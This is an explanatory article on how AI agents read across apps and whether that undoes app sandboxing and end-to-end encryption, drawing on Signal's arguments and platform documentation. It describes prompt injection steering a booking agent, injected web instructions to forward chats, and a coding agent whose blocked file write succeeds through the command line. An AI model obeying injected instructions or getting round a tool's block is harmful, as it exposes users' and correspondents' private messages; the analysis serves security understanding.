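# AI agents, app sandboxing and end-to-end encryption

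## What app isolation and end-to-end encryption promise

App isolation and end-to-end encryption are the two main protections for private data on phones and computers. Operating systems such as Android, iOS and Windows isolate apps by keeping each program's data apart from the other programs on the device. Messaging services such as WhatsApp, Signal and iMessage use end-to-end encryption so that only the people writing to each other can read their messages, and the service cannot. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, such as reading, clicking, sending or buying, to complete a task for a user. When a task involves several apps, the agent needs data that both protections withhold. Whether it can have that data without undoing the protections depends on what engineers originally promised, which is less than many users think.

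### Separating programs

The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each running program, or process, its own memory and stops it from reading the memory of others. For files, desktop systems long separated only the users of a shared machine. Every program had all the rights of the user who started it, so a game could open that user's tax returns. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), Google's own account of Android's design, notes that ransomware can rewrite every file its victim can open without breaking any rule of such a system.

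Phones isolate apps from one another. Android gives every app its own user ID, a number that older systems used to tell human users apart, and runs the app in its own process with its own directory. The kernel then keeps a game out of a banking app's files, much as it once kept one employee out of another's. In this arrangement, called the app sandbox, an app can reach only its own data and whatever the user or the system explicitly grants. According to Android's *Application Sandbox* page, breaking out of the sandbox on a properly configured device generally requires compromising the kernel. iPhones achieve the same result slightly differently. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* states that each third-party app has a home directory with a randomly assigned location and can reach information outside it only through services that the system provides.

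A permission, usually granted by the user, lets an app reach something outside its sandbox. When a weather app requests the phone's location, the location service looks up the app's user ID and provides the location only if the records show that the app has permission. Android sorts permissions by risk and grants those with the least risk automatically at installation. For contacts, location or the microphone, the app has to show the user a prompt while running. For especially powerful permissions, such as drawing over other apps, the user has to turn on a switch in the settings. Apple's *Protecting app access to user data* gives a similar list, which includes calendars, contacts, photos and the microphone. On Macs, it also includes recording the screen and monitoring keystrokes.

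Android's permission grants have become narrower. Through version 5, users accepted everything an app asked for when they installed it, and Google concluded that people were not equipped to make that decision. Version 6 moved sensitive requests to the moment of use, version 10 added an "only while using the app" option for location, and version 11 added one-time grants.

Two principles lie behind these protections. Both are among the eight that Saltzer and Schroeder set out for designing protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. If a program then goes wrong, or an attacker takes it over, the damage is limited to what that program could reach. Complete mediation means that the system should check every access to every object for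 authority, during start-up and recovery as well as in normal running. This requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and phones use the app's user ID. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings that a design which breaks one should be looked at again, not as proof that it is insecure.

### How data moves between apps

Apps would be of little use if they couldn't exchange anything with other apps, so operating systems provide controlled ways to do so. One is the share sheet, the menu that appears when a user presses "share" on, say, a photo. Mayrhofer and colleagues use it to illustrate Android's basic rule of multi-party consent, under which an action goes ahead only if the user, the developers of the apps involved and the platform all agree. The developers consent through their apps, one of which offers the photo while the other accepts it. The user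 consents by choosing where to send it. The platform carries the photo across and makes sure that the receiving app gets nothing else in the transfer.

With a file picker, an app that needs a document asks the system to open a window with the user's files, and the system gives the app only the file the user selects. The clipboard is much less restricted. For years, any app on a phone could read whatever the user had last copied, although Roesner, Kohno and colleagues found in user studies that people expected copied text to stay private until they pasted it (*User-Driven Access Control*, 2012). Android restricted access to the clipboard in version 10.

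Roesner and colleagues wanted to extend the file picker's approach to everything a user owns. In their prototype, an app can embed a camera button that belongs to the system. Pressing it takes the picture and grants the permission, with no separate prompt. The scheme is safe only if the person pressing the button has seen it, and much of the engineering is there to ensure this. The kernel passes on only input from physical devices, such as a touchscreen or keyboard. It also activates a button only after the button has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so that a malicious app cannot slide it under a moving finger.

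Permission prompts are a poorer way of finding out what the user wants. Roesner and colleagues observed that, in the systems of their day, users who already meant to grant access found the prompts pointless and learned to dismiss them. Google's engineers also warn against prompting too often, and where possible they let the user share a single contact with an app instead of the whole address book.

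### How end-to-end encryption works

A messaging service stands between the people who use it. When Ana writes to Ben, her message goes to the service's server and from there to Ben's phone. Ordinary encryption of the connection protects both legs of the journey, but the server in the middle still has the message as plaintext, that is, in readable form. A thief who breaks into the server can read it, and so can an employee, or a government that orders the company to hand it over. End-to-end encryption takes away the server's ability to read the message while leaving it the job of delivery:

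1. When Ben sets up the app, his phone generates pairs of keys. It sends the public half of each pair to the server and keeps the private half. The server never has access to a private key, as WhatsApp (2016) specified in its security white paper.
2. Ana's phone fetches Ben's public keys and combines them with its own keys to work out a secret that only the two phones can compute.
3. From that secret it derives a key, scrambles the message with it and sends off the result, the ciphertext.
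4. The server passes the ciphertext on. It holds no key that would open it.
5. Ben's phone derives the same key, turns the ciphertext back into plaintext and displays it.

WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption* adds that the keys change with every message. Changing keys and deleting the old ones gives modern messaging protocols forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's key cannot use it to open last month's messages. The procedure is weakest at its second step, where a dishonest server could give Ana its own public key and read every message that follows. Ana and Ben can rule this out by checking that their phones compute the same 60-digit code from the keys in use.

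The core guarantee has an exact form. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025), in *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI*, give the standard definition: an adversary who knows the length of a message cannot guess any function of its content with noticeably more success than random guessing would bring. In symbols, let *m* be the message, *c* its ciphertext, and *f(m)* the answer to any question that the content of *m* settles. Somebody who holds *c* and has realistic computing power should do no better at guessing *f(m)*, apart from a negligible margin, than somebody who knows only how long *m* is. (Both may guess well when the answer is obvious. Most long English messages contain the word "the", and no cipher can hide that.)

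The phrase "any function" makes this promise much stronger than a promise to keep the wording secret. An outsider should not be able to learn the first letter of the message, or whether it mentions a certain name. A summary is also a function of the message's content, and so is a label such as "about money" or "probably spam". A service that receives only such a label still learns something that, under the guarantee, only the sender and recipient should know.

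End-to-end encryption protects only the content of messages, so the service that delivers them usually still learns who wrote to whom, and when. Some content is also excluded. WhatsApp does not end-to-end encrypt payments, because banks have to process them, or chats with businesses that let Meta, WhatsApp's owner, store the messages or answer them with AI. Even a link preview often requires a third party to process the link, which Knodel and colleagues consider, strictly speaking, a violation of end-to-end encryption.

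Each end, or endpoint, is a sender or recipient together with the devices on which they read their messages. Exactly where an end stops is disputed. *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, Celi and colleagues, 2023) proposed a definition to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that sets technical standards for the internet, but the proposal expired without adoption.

### What both protections leave out

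Neither protection covers a compromised device. According to Knodel and colleagues, end-to-end encryption works as promised only if the app's code is correct, the hardware is secure and the users take reasonable care. Malware that has taken over Ben's phone can read whatever Ben can. The sandbox similarly depends on a secure kernel, and Google's engineers accept that many of Android's assurances lapse once an attacker controls the kernel. Some phones keep cryptographic keys in separate hardware that even a compromised kernel cannot read, but an attacker who can send requests to that hardware may be able to make it decrypt data without ever seeing the key.

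The protections also stop applying once data has arrived. Ben can forward Ana's message, read it out at dinner or take a screenshot. Signal offers disappearing messages, which erase themselves after a set time, but it acknowledges on their help page that a recipient who really wants a record can photograph the screen with another camera. Similarly, a photo editor that has properly received a photo, and has network access, can send that photo anywhere. Preventing this would require a stronger property that Saltzer and Schroeder called confinement, under which a program may use data but cannot release it. Roesner and colleagues left such leaks outside the scope of their design and referred to information flow control, which labels data by source and secrecy and blocks actions that would send it where its label forbids.

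The designers took some things for granted and so did not promise them. The first is a neutral operating system. The sandbox needs the system to enforce the separation between apps impartially. Encrypted messaging needs it too, since the messaging app displays every decrypted message and receives every typed one through it. Mayrhofer and colleagues recognized that the platform is one of the parties whose consent Android requires, yet also enforces that rule on all the others. Considered as a single entity, they write, it would have "overreaching power over all other parties". They answer that Android consists of many components that limit one another, though they concede that some of the asymmetry remains. This is a good defense against bugs and break-ins, but it does less for a user who worries that the system's maker will itself decide to build something that reads across apps.

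Both protections also depend on programs not routinely reading other programs' screens. Roesner and colleagues assume in their system model that one app cannot access another's pixels. In Google's threat model for Android, an app is an attacker if it scrapes confidential text from another app's display or injects taps into another app's interface. Accessibility services are an old exception. They are an operating system feature, made for disabled users, that lets a program read the screen and operate other apps. Android requires the user's consent for them, and Google has had to restrict them because other developers abused them.

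Finally, a person decides what crosses these boundaries. Desktop systems treated a program as acting for whoever started it. Android's designers rejected that idea and wrote that apps are not "fully authorized agents for user actions". They saw this as protecting users, because if no app can do everything its user can, nobody can trick the user into giving one app access to the data of all the others. The share sheet, the file picker and the forward button in a chat are all built on the expectation that someone looks at the item and its destination before it moves.

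### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training lets the model answer questions, summarise documents and write plans. The model itself only produces output, so to make an agent, a developer adds ordinary software that acts on that output.

That software gives the model tools, which are operations the software carries out when the model outputs a request, such as searching a mailbox, opening a file, tapping a button on the screen, sending a message or making a payment. The model also needs a context window, which contains the text and images it uses to produce its next step. Anything the model needs to take into account about the task has to be in that window. If an agent seems to remember its user from last week, the software has usually saved notes and copied them back into the window.

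Suppose a user asks an agent to find the restaurant address that Ben sent and book a taxi for eight o'clock. The software puts the request in the model's context window, along with a description of the available tools. The model replies with a call to the message-search tool, and the software runs the search and adds the result to the window. The model then calls the taxi app with the address from Ben's message, accepts the price and reports to the user. By then the window contains part of a private chat, the user's own address and a taxi booking, which came from separate apps and now form one piece of text. The user asked only for the errand, and the model chose which messages to read and what to pass to the taxi company.

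It matters where the model runs and who made the agent. A small model fits on a phone, so processing can be endpoint-local, meaning that it happens entirely on the user's own physical device. Larger models run on a company's servers, so the contents of the window have to be sent there. Some products send them to special hardware designed to keep the computation secret even from the machine's owner. An OS-level agent, such as Apple's Siri AI or Gemini on Android, comes from the maker of the operating system and is part of it. A third-party agent is one the user installs, and it starts out like any other program.

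*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the inside of an agent to an operating system. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, and the tools correspond to the programs and system calls (requests to the kernel) available to that user. The comparison fails on protection. An operating system enforces its boundaries in the kernel, out of reach of the user's processes. In many agents like OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, the model, tools, memory and file access share a single zone of trust. The operating system still checks the system calls that the agent makes from inside that zone, but it doesn't check what the data means. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that a tool's reply containing a malicious instruction is well-formed data and violates no rule about system calls.

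## The argument that agents break both protections by design

Signal makes an encrypted messenger but no operating system, so its app depends on Apple's, Google's and Microsoft's systems. Since early 2025 its leaders have argued that the way AI agents work undoes both app isolation and end-to-end encryption. Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, made this argument at the Slush conference in Helsinki in November 2025. She said that an agent's access to Signal messages "really nullifies our reason for being" (Nolan, 2025, *Signal’s president warns AI agents are a threat to the internet’s security*). A month later she and Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's vice president of strategy and global affairs, gave a talk on it at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly gathering of hackers in Germany. In January 2026 Whittaker repeated the argument to Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum in Davos, as CyberInsider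 reported.

Whittaker and Tiwari don't number their steps, but the argument has four premises:

1. A useful agent must read and act across apps.
2. It needs the content of those apps as plaintext.
3. The content meets in one context window.
4. Whoever steers or reads that context gets what every app held.

On this argument, an app's guarantee becomes only as strong as the agent's. An attacker who can't break Signal's encryption can attack the agent instead.

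People who build agents agree that they have to work across apps. *AgentOS* (2026), a proposal for an operating system built around agents, states that agents "require broad system-level access". In the Congress talk, transcribed in Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*, Whittaker cites a 1998 textbook by Sutton and Barto, who write that an agent has to sense the state of its environment. Software companies now call this "context", she says, and in practice it means the user's data. In an Apple demonstration in June 2026, a presenter asked Siri AI to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri fetched the schedule from the internet, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's message history, drafted an invitation with a menu and prepared to send it to a group chat, according to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*.

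In March 2025, Whittaker argued that agents need access to plaintext. Slashdot quotes her as saying that an agent would read each app's database "probably in the clear", because no model can do the work on encrypted data. In a video from Davos on Dailymotion, she describes an agent that plans a birthday party with the user's calendar, credit card, browser and Signal account, and brings it all together in "a shared context window".

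At a UN conference in Geneva in July 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025), she gave an example of someone steering the agent. An agent is booking a restaurant and reads the replies from the user's friends, who can come at nine. A hacker slips in a message that says eight, and the agent follows it. This is prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in the content it reads.

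Whittaker often says that agents have "root" access, the deepest level of permission on a machine. In Geneva she admitted that she uses the word colloquially and that not every agent technically has root access. The argument doesn't depend on it, since an agent that can read the screen can read a chat. The argument also applies to apps other than messengers. She pointed out that Spotify keeps its listening data from other companies and could lose it to any agent that makes playlists.

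CyberInsider reports a case in which an agent created a way around Signal's encryption. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, found hundreds of control panels for Clawdbot, an open-source agent framework, open to the public internet. One operator had put the credentials for linking a new device to a Signal account into such a panel. Anyone who found it could pair a device and read the messages without breaking the encryption. The cause was a careless installation, so the case is better evidence that agents can undermine encryption than that they do so by design.

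### Counting the paths in one dinner

Suppose a user wants to have dinner with three friends. The errand involves four apps: messages to ask the friends, a calendar to find a free evening, a payment card app for the deposit and a web browser to book the restaurant. Say that a path runs from one app to another if content in the first can get into the second, or set something off there, without the user doing anything. With four separate apps there are no such paths. The user reads "Thursday works" in the chat and types Thursday into the booking form. If the restaurant's web page contained an order to forward the chat to a stranger, nothing would happen. (The zero is slightly idealised, since an app with the calendar permission can already read the calendar.)

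When one agent runs the errand, content from each of the four apps can enter its context window and affect any of the other three, which opens up to 4 × 3 = 12 paths. For *n* apps, the maximum is *n*(*n* − 1). Adding a fifth app, such as email, would raise it to 20, and ten apps would give 90.

Twelve is an upper bound because, besides a shared window, a path requires a tool that reads from the first app, another that acts in the second, and no person in between. If the payment tool can charge the card but never shows the model the card number or the statement, the three paths out of the card app close. If the agent can read the calendar but not write to it, two more close. If the user has to approve every payment, the three paths into the card app don't count, because they pass through a person. With all three limits in place, four paths remain: messages to web, web to messages, calendar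 to messages, and calendar to web.

Those four paths include the two that a thief needs, one to carry an instruction from a web page to the messages and one to carry the messages out to the web. According to Scientific American, the programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the underlying combination, an assistant that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can transmit information. Closing two thirds of the paths hasn't removed that combination. A dinner agent could hardly do without either of the two paths a thief needs, because it has to ask the friends and book the table. The number of open paths measures how much an agent connects, but it is a poor guide to how much danger the user is in.

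### How much the agent has to see

Many errands don't require full access to four apps. To find an evening, the agent needs to know when the user is free, but not the name of the clinic in Tuesday's entry. It needs access to one group chat out of perhaps hundreds, and permission to pay one deposit. Whittaker raised this objection herself at the Congress. In the Learning Library transcript, she said that one can cut an agent off from everything but email, but that this "limits its agency" and leaves something much narrower than the general-purpose butler in the advertisements.

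This reply is a substantial concession, because it justifies the need for broad access only for the product that companies promise. Whether a more modest agent would be useful enough remains open. Whittaker's own statements differ on whether the problems are inherent in agents. In Geneva, Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist* asked whether she objected to agents as such or to how companies build them. She answered that it was "an implementation concern", according to Digital Watch's transcript. Five months later, at the Congress, she called the problems fundamental. A month after that, in Davos, she said there were ways to do it better.

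The coconut cookies example is a better reply than the advertisements example. Nobody setting up Siri's access for a football party would have thought to include an old message about baking, and Siri could identify that message as relevant only by searching the message history. An agent can therefore need to search nearly all of an app's data even when it uses very little of it. Somebody has to choose narrow permissions in advance, so they work badly for such open-ended requests. Routine errands, such as paying a known bill, are an exception: narrow permissions work quite well for them, so the premise that agents need broad access doesn't hold there.

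### Whether the endpoints were ever protected

Other software has always handled messages in plaintext on the user's device. A keyboard receives every word before the messenger encrypts it, a screen reader speaks incoming messages aloud to blind users, and a backup may copy the whole history. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, in January 2025 that end-to-end encryption doesn't dictate what happens to data after delivery. The formal definition supports this, since it concerns only the ciphertext, and an agent on Ben's phone reads the decrypted message.

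The history of backups weakens the objection. In the same post, Green recounts how companies that had encrypted messages went on to encrypt the data on the phone itself, and how Google then introduced end-to-end encryption for phone backups by default, with Apple following "somewhat belatedly". Plaintext backups had never violated the definition of end-to-end encryption, but the companies added encryption anyway, presumably because users who want private messages don't much care which part of the system leaks them.

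Screen readers are a harder comparison because they use the same access. Recall, a Windows feature from Microsoft, takes a picture of the screen every few seconds. When Signal blocked Recall, it also interfered with the screen reader NVDA because, as Tiwari explained at the Congress, both rely on the same access. A screen reader speaks the text to the user without keeping it, while Recall, in Tiwari's description, turned it into a permanent, searchable database that included decrypted messages. An agent acts on what it reads. If a message contains an instruction to forward the whole chat to a stranger, an agent may carry it out, whereas a screen reader would only read it aloud.

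The old exceptions show that encryption never kept plaintext away from other software on the phone, but agents could still leave users worse off. That depends largely on where the agent's model runs. In March 2025 Whittaker thought a sufficiently powerful model would almost certainly run on a cloud server. At the Congress she acknowledged that models could also run on the device, but said the most capable ones needed the cloud. Green also expected much of the work to move to servers. He thought fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, was practical only for very small models.

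Siri AI runs on the phone and, for harder requests, on Apple's servers. If the plaintext stays on the phone, the agent is one more program that the user has to trust there. If it leaves, a company's servers again process readable messages, and the user's privacy depends on how well the company has blocked its own access to them.

### What the shared window gives away

Most agents do bring everything together in one place, at least by default. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the output of tools and the contents of files all reach one model, which cannot tell them apart. The model's output then runs with the user's full authority, unless an approval prompt or a sandbox around the whole agent stops it.

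A developer could instead divide the task so that the model reading web pages never sees the chats. Whittaker remarked at the Congress that agents generally rely on several models, so an agent doesn't have to put everything in one context window. But dividing the work helps only if each part also gets fewer permissions. Li and colleagues tested three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that the sub-agents an agent starts to do part of a job inherit its permissions.

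Someone who reads the agent's context window gets only the excerpts the agent fetched, not everything every app held. A copy found in a server log might contain a few messages, a free Thursday and the name of a restaurant. An attacker who steers the agent can make it fetch more, but only what its tools can reach.

The severity of an attack therefore depends on the limits around those tools, and in coding agents these can be weak. Li and colleagues found that when the file tool blocked a write, the same write succeeded through the command line, because the check covered only the file tool rather than the whole process. A phone is stricter than a developer's laptop because the app sandbox still confines a third-party agent, but an OS-level agent gets whatever access its maker gives it.

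### Whether consent answers the argument

The user did ask for the dinner, and may well have switched the agent on for such tasks. In the Learning Library transcript, Whittaker responds by comparing this to letting five men into the house to fix the plumbing, on condition that they get a copy of the keys, can let in anyone they like and can go through everything. It is hard to say what the owner agreed to beyond the repair.

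Whittaker cites Russell and Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, for the idea that an agent can act without confirmation. Planning a trip from Paris to Berlin could take hundreds of requests to other services, and a program that stopped for confirmation at each one would save its user little work. She said people would also tire of the prompts, as they have of cookie banners.

This makes the choice look starker than it is. An agent can ask for approval before the few steps that matter most, such as a payment or a message to a new person, and do the rest on its own. In the dinner example, requiring approval for payments was enough to put a person back on three paths. Asking for the user's consent does much less to protect the other people in the conversation. Nabil Benamar, a professor at Moulay Ismail University in Morocco, points out in CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint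 Privacy* that a recipient's agent can read a message and the sender has no way to know. Even if Ana refuses every agent on her own phone, Ben's agent can still read what she writes to him.

### Three claims that people run together

Agents have not broken the cipher, and Signal doesn't believe they have. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, wrote that years of expert scrutiny had shown the company's code and encryption protocol to be robust. Some of Signal's other wording can suggest otherwise. In their abstract for the Congress, Tiwari and Whittaker, in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, promised to show that surveillance by the operating system makes end-to-end encryption "effectively useless". That is too strong even as a practical claim, because someone who taps the network or breaks into Signal's servers still gets only ciphertext, and has to attack the phones or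 the agent's provider instead. Moxie Marlinspike, Signal's co-founder, says nobody knows whether AI could one day break the mathematics, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*.

The claim that the app's guarantee no longer holds is true only when someone in the conversation has an agent and that agent can reach the app. Reaching apps has become easier because Google and Apple have both released operating system features that can read what is in them, according to *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026). But agents can't always reach an app. iPhone users have been able to exclude chosen apps from Siri AI since iOS 27.2, according to *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* (Klosowski, 2026), and Signal now blocks some agents by default.

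Whittaker put the argument most carefully in November 2026, when she said that agents undermine Signal's ability to "independently guarantee privacy". A critic could answer that the guarantee was never independent, because a messenger has always needed a neutral operating system. Whittaker accepts that premise, and said at the Congress that app developers have no choice but to trust the system. But trusting Apple not to read chats was easier when Apple sold nothing that needed to read them. When an assistant needs to read them, Signal's promise depends on another company's default settings, which can change with any update.

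*The provider's promise misleads users.* This claim is arguable. Green separates the technical guarantee of encryption from what a company tells customers. He imagines an iPhone that receives a message securely and then uploads the plaintext to other servers, where Apple can decrypt it. Apple would still be using end-to-end encryption "in the dullest technical sense", but he doubts it would be keeping its broader promise that it can't decrypt the data. He also imagines a WhatsApp group in which one member turns on a service that sends everyone's messages to WhatsApp, and asks whether the chat's privacy notice would still be accurate.

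Whether an agent breaks the promise of end-to-end encryption depends partly on who runs it and what the company says about it. Nolan reports that Meta says its assistant can't read messages unless someone explicitly sends them to it. If so, the promise still holds for every message that nobody shares with the assistant. Signal's problem is that other companies' agents can make its promise untrue. The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* reports that in June 2026 Whittaker called an agent with access to Signal "a kind of a backdoor". The word usually means a hidden way in. If Ben knowingly switches on an agent, it is still hidden from Ana, who believes that only she and Ben can read the chat.

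## How an agent gets at another app's data

On phones and desktops, an agent can get another app's data in six ways: capturing the screen, using an accessibility service, reading notifications, searching the system's index, calling an action that the app has declared for assistants, or opening the app's files. These differ most in how much the app's developer controls what the agent gets. A developer who declares an action chooses what an agent can get from it, while screen reading gives the agent whatever the user can see, without the developer choosing it.

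| Route | How the agent gets the data | Who allows it | The sandbox rule | What the source app learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen capture | Takes a picture of the display and extracts the text | The system's maker and the user | Formally respected, in practice bypassed | Usually nothing; some Android versions let it detect an attempt |
| Accessibility service | Reads the text of buttons, labels and fields, and can press them | The user, with one switch for all apps | An official exception | It can't tell an agent from a screen reader |
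| Notifications | Reads text that the app gave the system to display | The user | Respected, because the app released the text | Nothing |
| Search index | Searches copies of content that apps gave the system | The developer; usually on by default for the user | Respected | What it contributed, but not what the agent looks up |
| Declared action | Asks the app to run one of its own functions | The developer, the system and usually the user | Respected | Each request, because its own code runs |
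| Files on disk | Opens the app's stored data | On desktops, often whoever starts the agent; on phones, only the system's maker | Enforced on phones, often absent on desktops | Nothing |

### Capturing the screen

Apps pass their windows to the operating system, which combines them into the image on the display. A messenger decrypts its messages before passing them on, so the system holds them as readable pixels. An OS-level agent can take a screenshot and run text recognition on it, or give it to a model that accepts images, without opening the messenger's directory or needing its keys.

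Reading the screen technically follows the sandbox rule, because the system grants the access. But most permissions on a phone cover something specific, such as one photo or the address book, while permission to read the screen covers a bank balance, a doctor's letter and a private chat. Android's designers also wanted the platform, the user and the app's developer to consent to every exchange between apps. Here the platform consents by building the feature and the user by switching it on, but nobody asks the developer of the app on the screen.

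Recall, a Windows feature, captures the screen every few seconds, so it builds up a record before anyone has asked a question. Recall isn't an agent, but an agent could use that record.

Apple released Siri AI with iOS 27 in September 2026, although Apple (2026) had announced in June that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not have it at launch. Siri AI's onscreen awareness starts when someone makes a request. Antonio Cancio, an engineer at Apple, told developers in a talk that Siri then understands the text on the screen, but "it's limited to exactly what's in the pixels". In his example of a music app showing an album, Siri can't play the third track from the pixels alone, and it may not be able to name the artist if the name isn't visible.

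Developers can give Siri more than the visible text by annotating what their app displays. For example, an annotation can identify the song that a row in a list stands for, so that Siri can look up details about the song or play it. An annotation for whole lists also lets Siri find items that the user has selected and then scrolled out of sight. Developers who want nothing to do with Siri, such as those of a private messenger, can omit the annotations, but their app still exposes its visible text.

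Gemini reads Android screens in a similar way. At first, users had to press a button to ask about what was on the screen. The news site Android Authority reported on a newer option that lets Gemini recognize when a question is about the screen and take a screenshot without being told to. According to Google's *Use screen actions to chat with the Gemini mobile app*, the feature works only in English and has separate switches for text and for screenshots. Android Authority also found that when Gemini shares a split screen with an app other than a browser, it captures the other app's window and blacks out its own.

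Gemini can also operate apps through their screens, which Google calls screen automation. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, when the user asks for a ride to the airport, for example, Gemini opens the ride app in a virtual phone environment on the device, reads its screen and taps its buttons in the background. The user can watch, stop the task or take over. Gemini may hand control back for passwords and payments, and it aims to ask before sending a message. The user can always allow screen automation, approve it each time or never allow it.

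In February 2026 Google offered screen automation as a preview on a few Samsung and Pixel phones, for selected food delivery, grocery and ride apps. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) told developers that this would extend their reach "with zero code". The technique works whether or not a developer has done anything to support it, so Google's list of supported apps is a policy choice. On November 19 Google also began giving Gemini similar abilities on Macs, according to *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning* (Keverenge, 2026).

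An app has little chance of detecting any of this. Whittaker wrote in November 2026 that on some versions of Android, Signal can detect when an assistant tries to read its screen. On iPhones with iOS 27, Signal blocks all screenshots by default, without first detecting an attempt.

### Accessibility services

A third-party agent can't rely on the privileges that Apple and Google give their own assistants. On Android and on desktops, its best substitute is the access that screen readers use. An accessibility service gets from an app a list of its labels, buttons and text fields, with the words in them, and can press the buttons or fill in the fields. The agent gets the exact text without having to recognize letters in a picture. iPhones don't offer third-party apps this kind of access to other apps.

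The app supplies the description itself, but it can't reliably tell whether a request is on behalf of a blind user or from an agent. A messenger that refused to answer would shut out the people the feature is meant for. The permission is also very broad. On Android, the user turns on a service once in the settings, and it can then normally read every app the user opens.

Whittaker's example is Muse, Meta's agent. She wrote that users are encouraged to grant it deep permissions during setup, and that "in many cases" such agents use accessibility settings, which she compared to a skeleton key. Cluley's *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages* repeats the point about Muse more firmly, but it summarizes her post and reports no independent test. Her claim is plausible because an agent without system privileges needs accessibility settings or a similar route to work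 across apps. But the claim comes from a competitor of Meta's WhatsApp, and Whittaker didn't specify which permissions Muse requests on which devices.

A user who grants this access during setup can't yet know which apps the agent will open or whose messages those apps will contain, and the access lasts until someone withdraws it.

### Notifications

When Ana's message arrives on Ben's phone, his messenger decrypts it and gives the operating system a notification to display, usually with her name and the first lines. The messenger's developer chose to let this text leave the sandbox, but only for Ben to read. On Android, however, Ben can let another app read all his notifications.

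The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, examined this route before iOS 27 came out. By default, the Gemini app had no access to notifications or to the text inside secure messengers. Users could grant access to notifications through a Google extension called Utilities, which could then read, summarize and answer them, including those from WhatsApp and Signal. EFF found no documentation of what Google collected in the process. Google answered its questions with a general statement that it uses data responsibly and gives users control. EFF took this to mean that no technical barrier keeps Google from accessing the text, though the reply neither establishes this nor rules it out.

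Apple was clearer at the time. It said that on-device models produce its notification summaries, and that the contents of unread messages don't go to its servers when Siri reads them out. In iOS 27, developers can also attach an identifier that links a notification to its message. In Cancio's demonstration with a sample chat app, the user hears a message through AirPods and answers "Reply", followed by the text, and Siri matches the reply to that message.

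Notifications give an agent less data than the screen does. They contain only new incoming messages, and only as much of each as the messaging app includes. But an agent that kept every notification for a year would have much of what other people had written to its user, and those people would see no sign of it.

### The system's search index

Operating systems keep an index so that users can find things without opening every app. On Apple's devices, this index is Spotlight, and apps contribute to it voluntarily. In Cancio's music app, the developer adds the playlists to the index, and the user can then find them through Spotlight's search box or ask Siri to play one. For some types of content, the index also supports semantic search, which matches items by meaning as well as by exact words. A request about dessert could find a message about cookies that never uses the word "dessert".

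According to Scientific American, a layer of Siri AI that Apple calls the "system orchestrator" coordinates data from this index, information on the screen and the tools that carry out actions inside apps. The football party in Apple's demonstration required both a search and an action. Users may not always notice whether they are using search or Siri. Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, pointed out that the two share an interface once Siri AI is on, so someone who pulls down on the screen to look for an app now also invokes Siri.

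The sandbox rule holds here because each app shares its own data, but the shared copy is stored outside the app. Cancio told developers to update the copy when the content changes and to delete it when the user deletes the original. If the developer of a messenger indexed its chats but forgot to delete the copies, a message that had disappeared from the conversation could still be found.

A developer can avoid making copies by having the app answer searches on demand. Apple suggests this for collections that are very large, change often or are stored on a server. Siri sends the app a structured query, such as the name of a song, and the app returns the matches. This is better for privacy because the app receives each query and can decline to answer it, whereas it receives no information about what Siri looks up in the index.

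Apps can also report their users' actions to the system, in what Apple calls interaction donations. Cancio's sample app makes a donation each time the user sends a message, and the system stores it in a temporary transcript. Siri may later infer which messenger the user prefers for a given contact. This is fairly harmless for a music player, but for an encrypted messenger it would give the system a record of whom the user writes to. The service's own server may already have that record, but the assistant previously did not.

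Developers decide what their apps contribute to Siri, usually without any decision by the user. heise online's *Siri learns from apps* reported, at the time of iOS 18.3, that a setting called "Learn from this app" was on for every installed app as soon as Siri or Apple Intelligence was active. Users can exclude an app, but they have to know that it contributes data. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, Siri's suggestions draw on emails, messages, notifications, browsing history and data donated by other apps, and the device processes this data locally.

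### Actions that apps declare

A developer can also offer an assistant specific functions of an app, such as "create a note" or "search emails". Apple's framework for this is App Intents and Google's is AppFunctions. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* sets out the procedure on Android:

1. The developer marks the functions that agents may use and describes each in plain language.
2. A software library generates a list of these functions, and Android adds them to a registry.
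3. An agent looks up what is available. It needs a special permission both to discover functions and to run them.
4. The model picks a function and fills in the details. The app runs its own code and returns the result.

In Google's example, a user asks an agent to find the noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The agent calls the email app's search function, picks out the ingredients from the result and passes them to a function in the shopping app. It never looks at either app's screen or files.

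Of all the routes, this is the closest to what the sandbox's designers wanted. The developer agrees by declaring the function, and each request goes through the app's own code, which can return an error or less data than the agent asked for. A calendar app could declare a function that tells an agent planning a dinner only whether Thursday evening is free, without revealing a clinic appointment on Tuesday.

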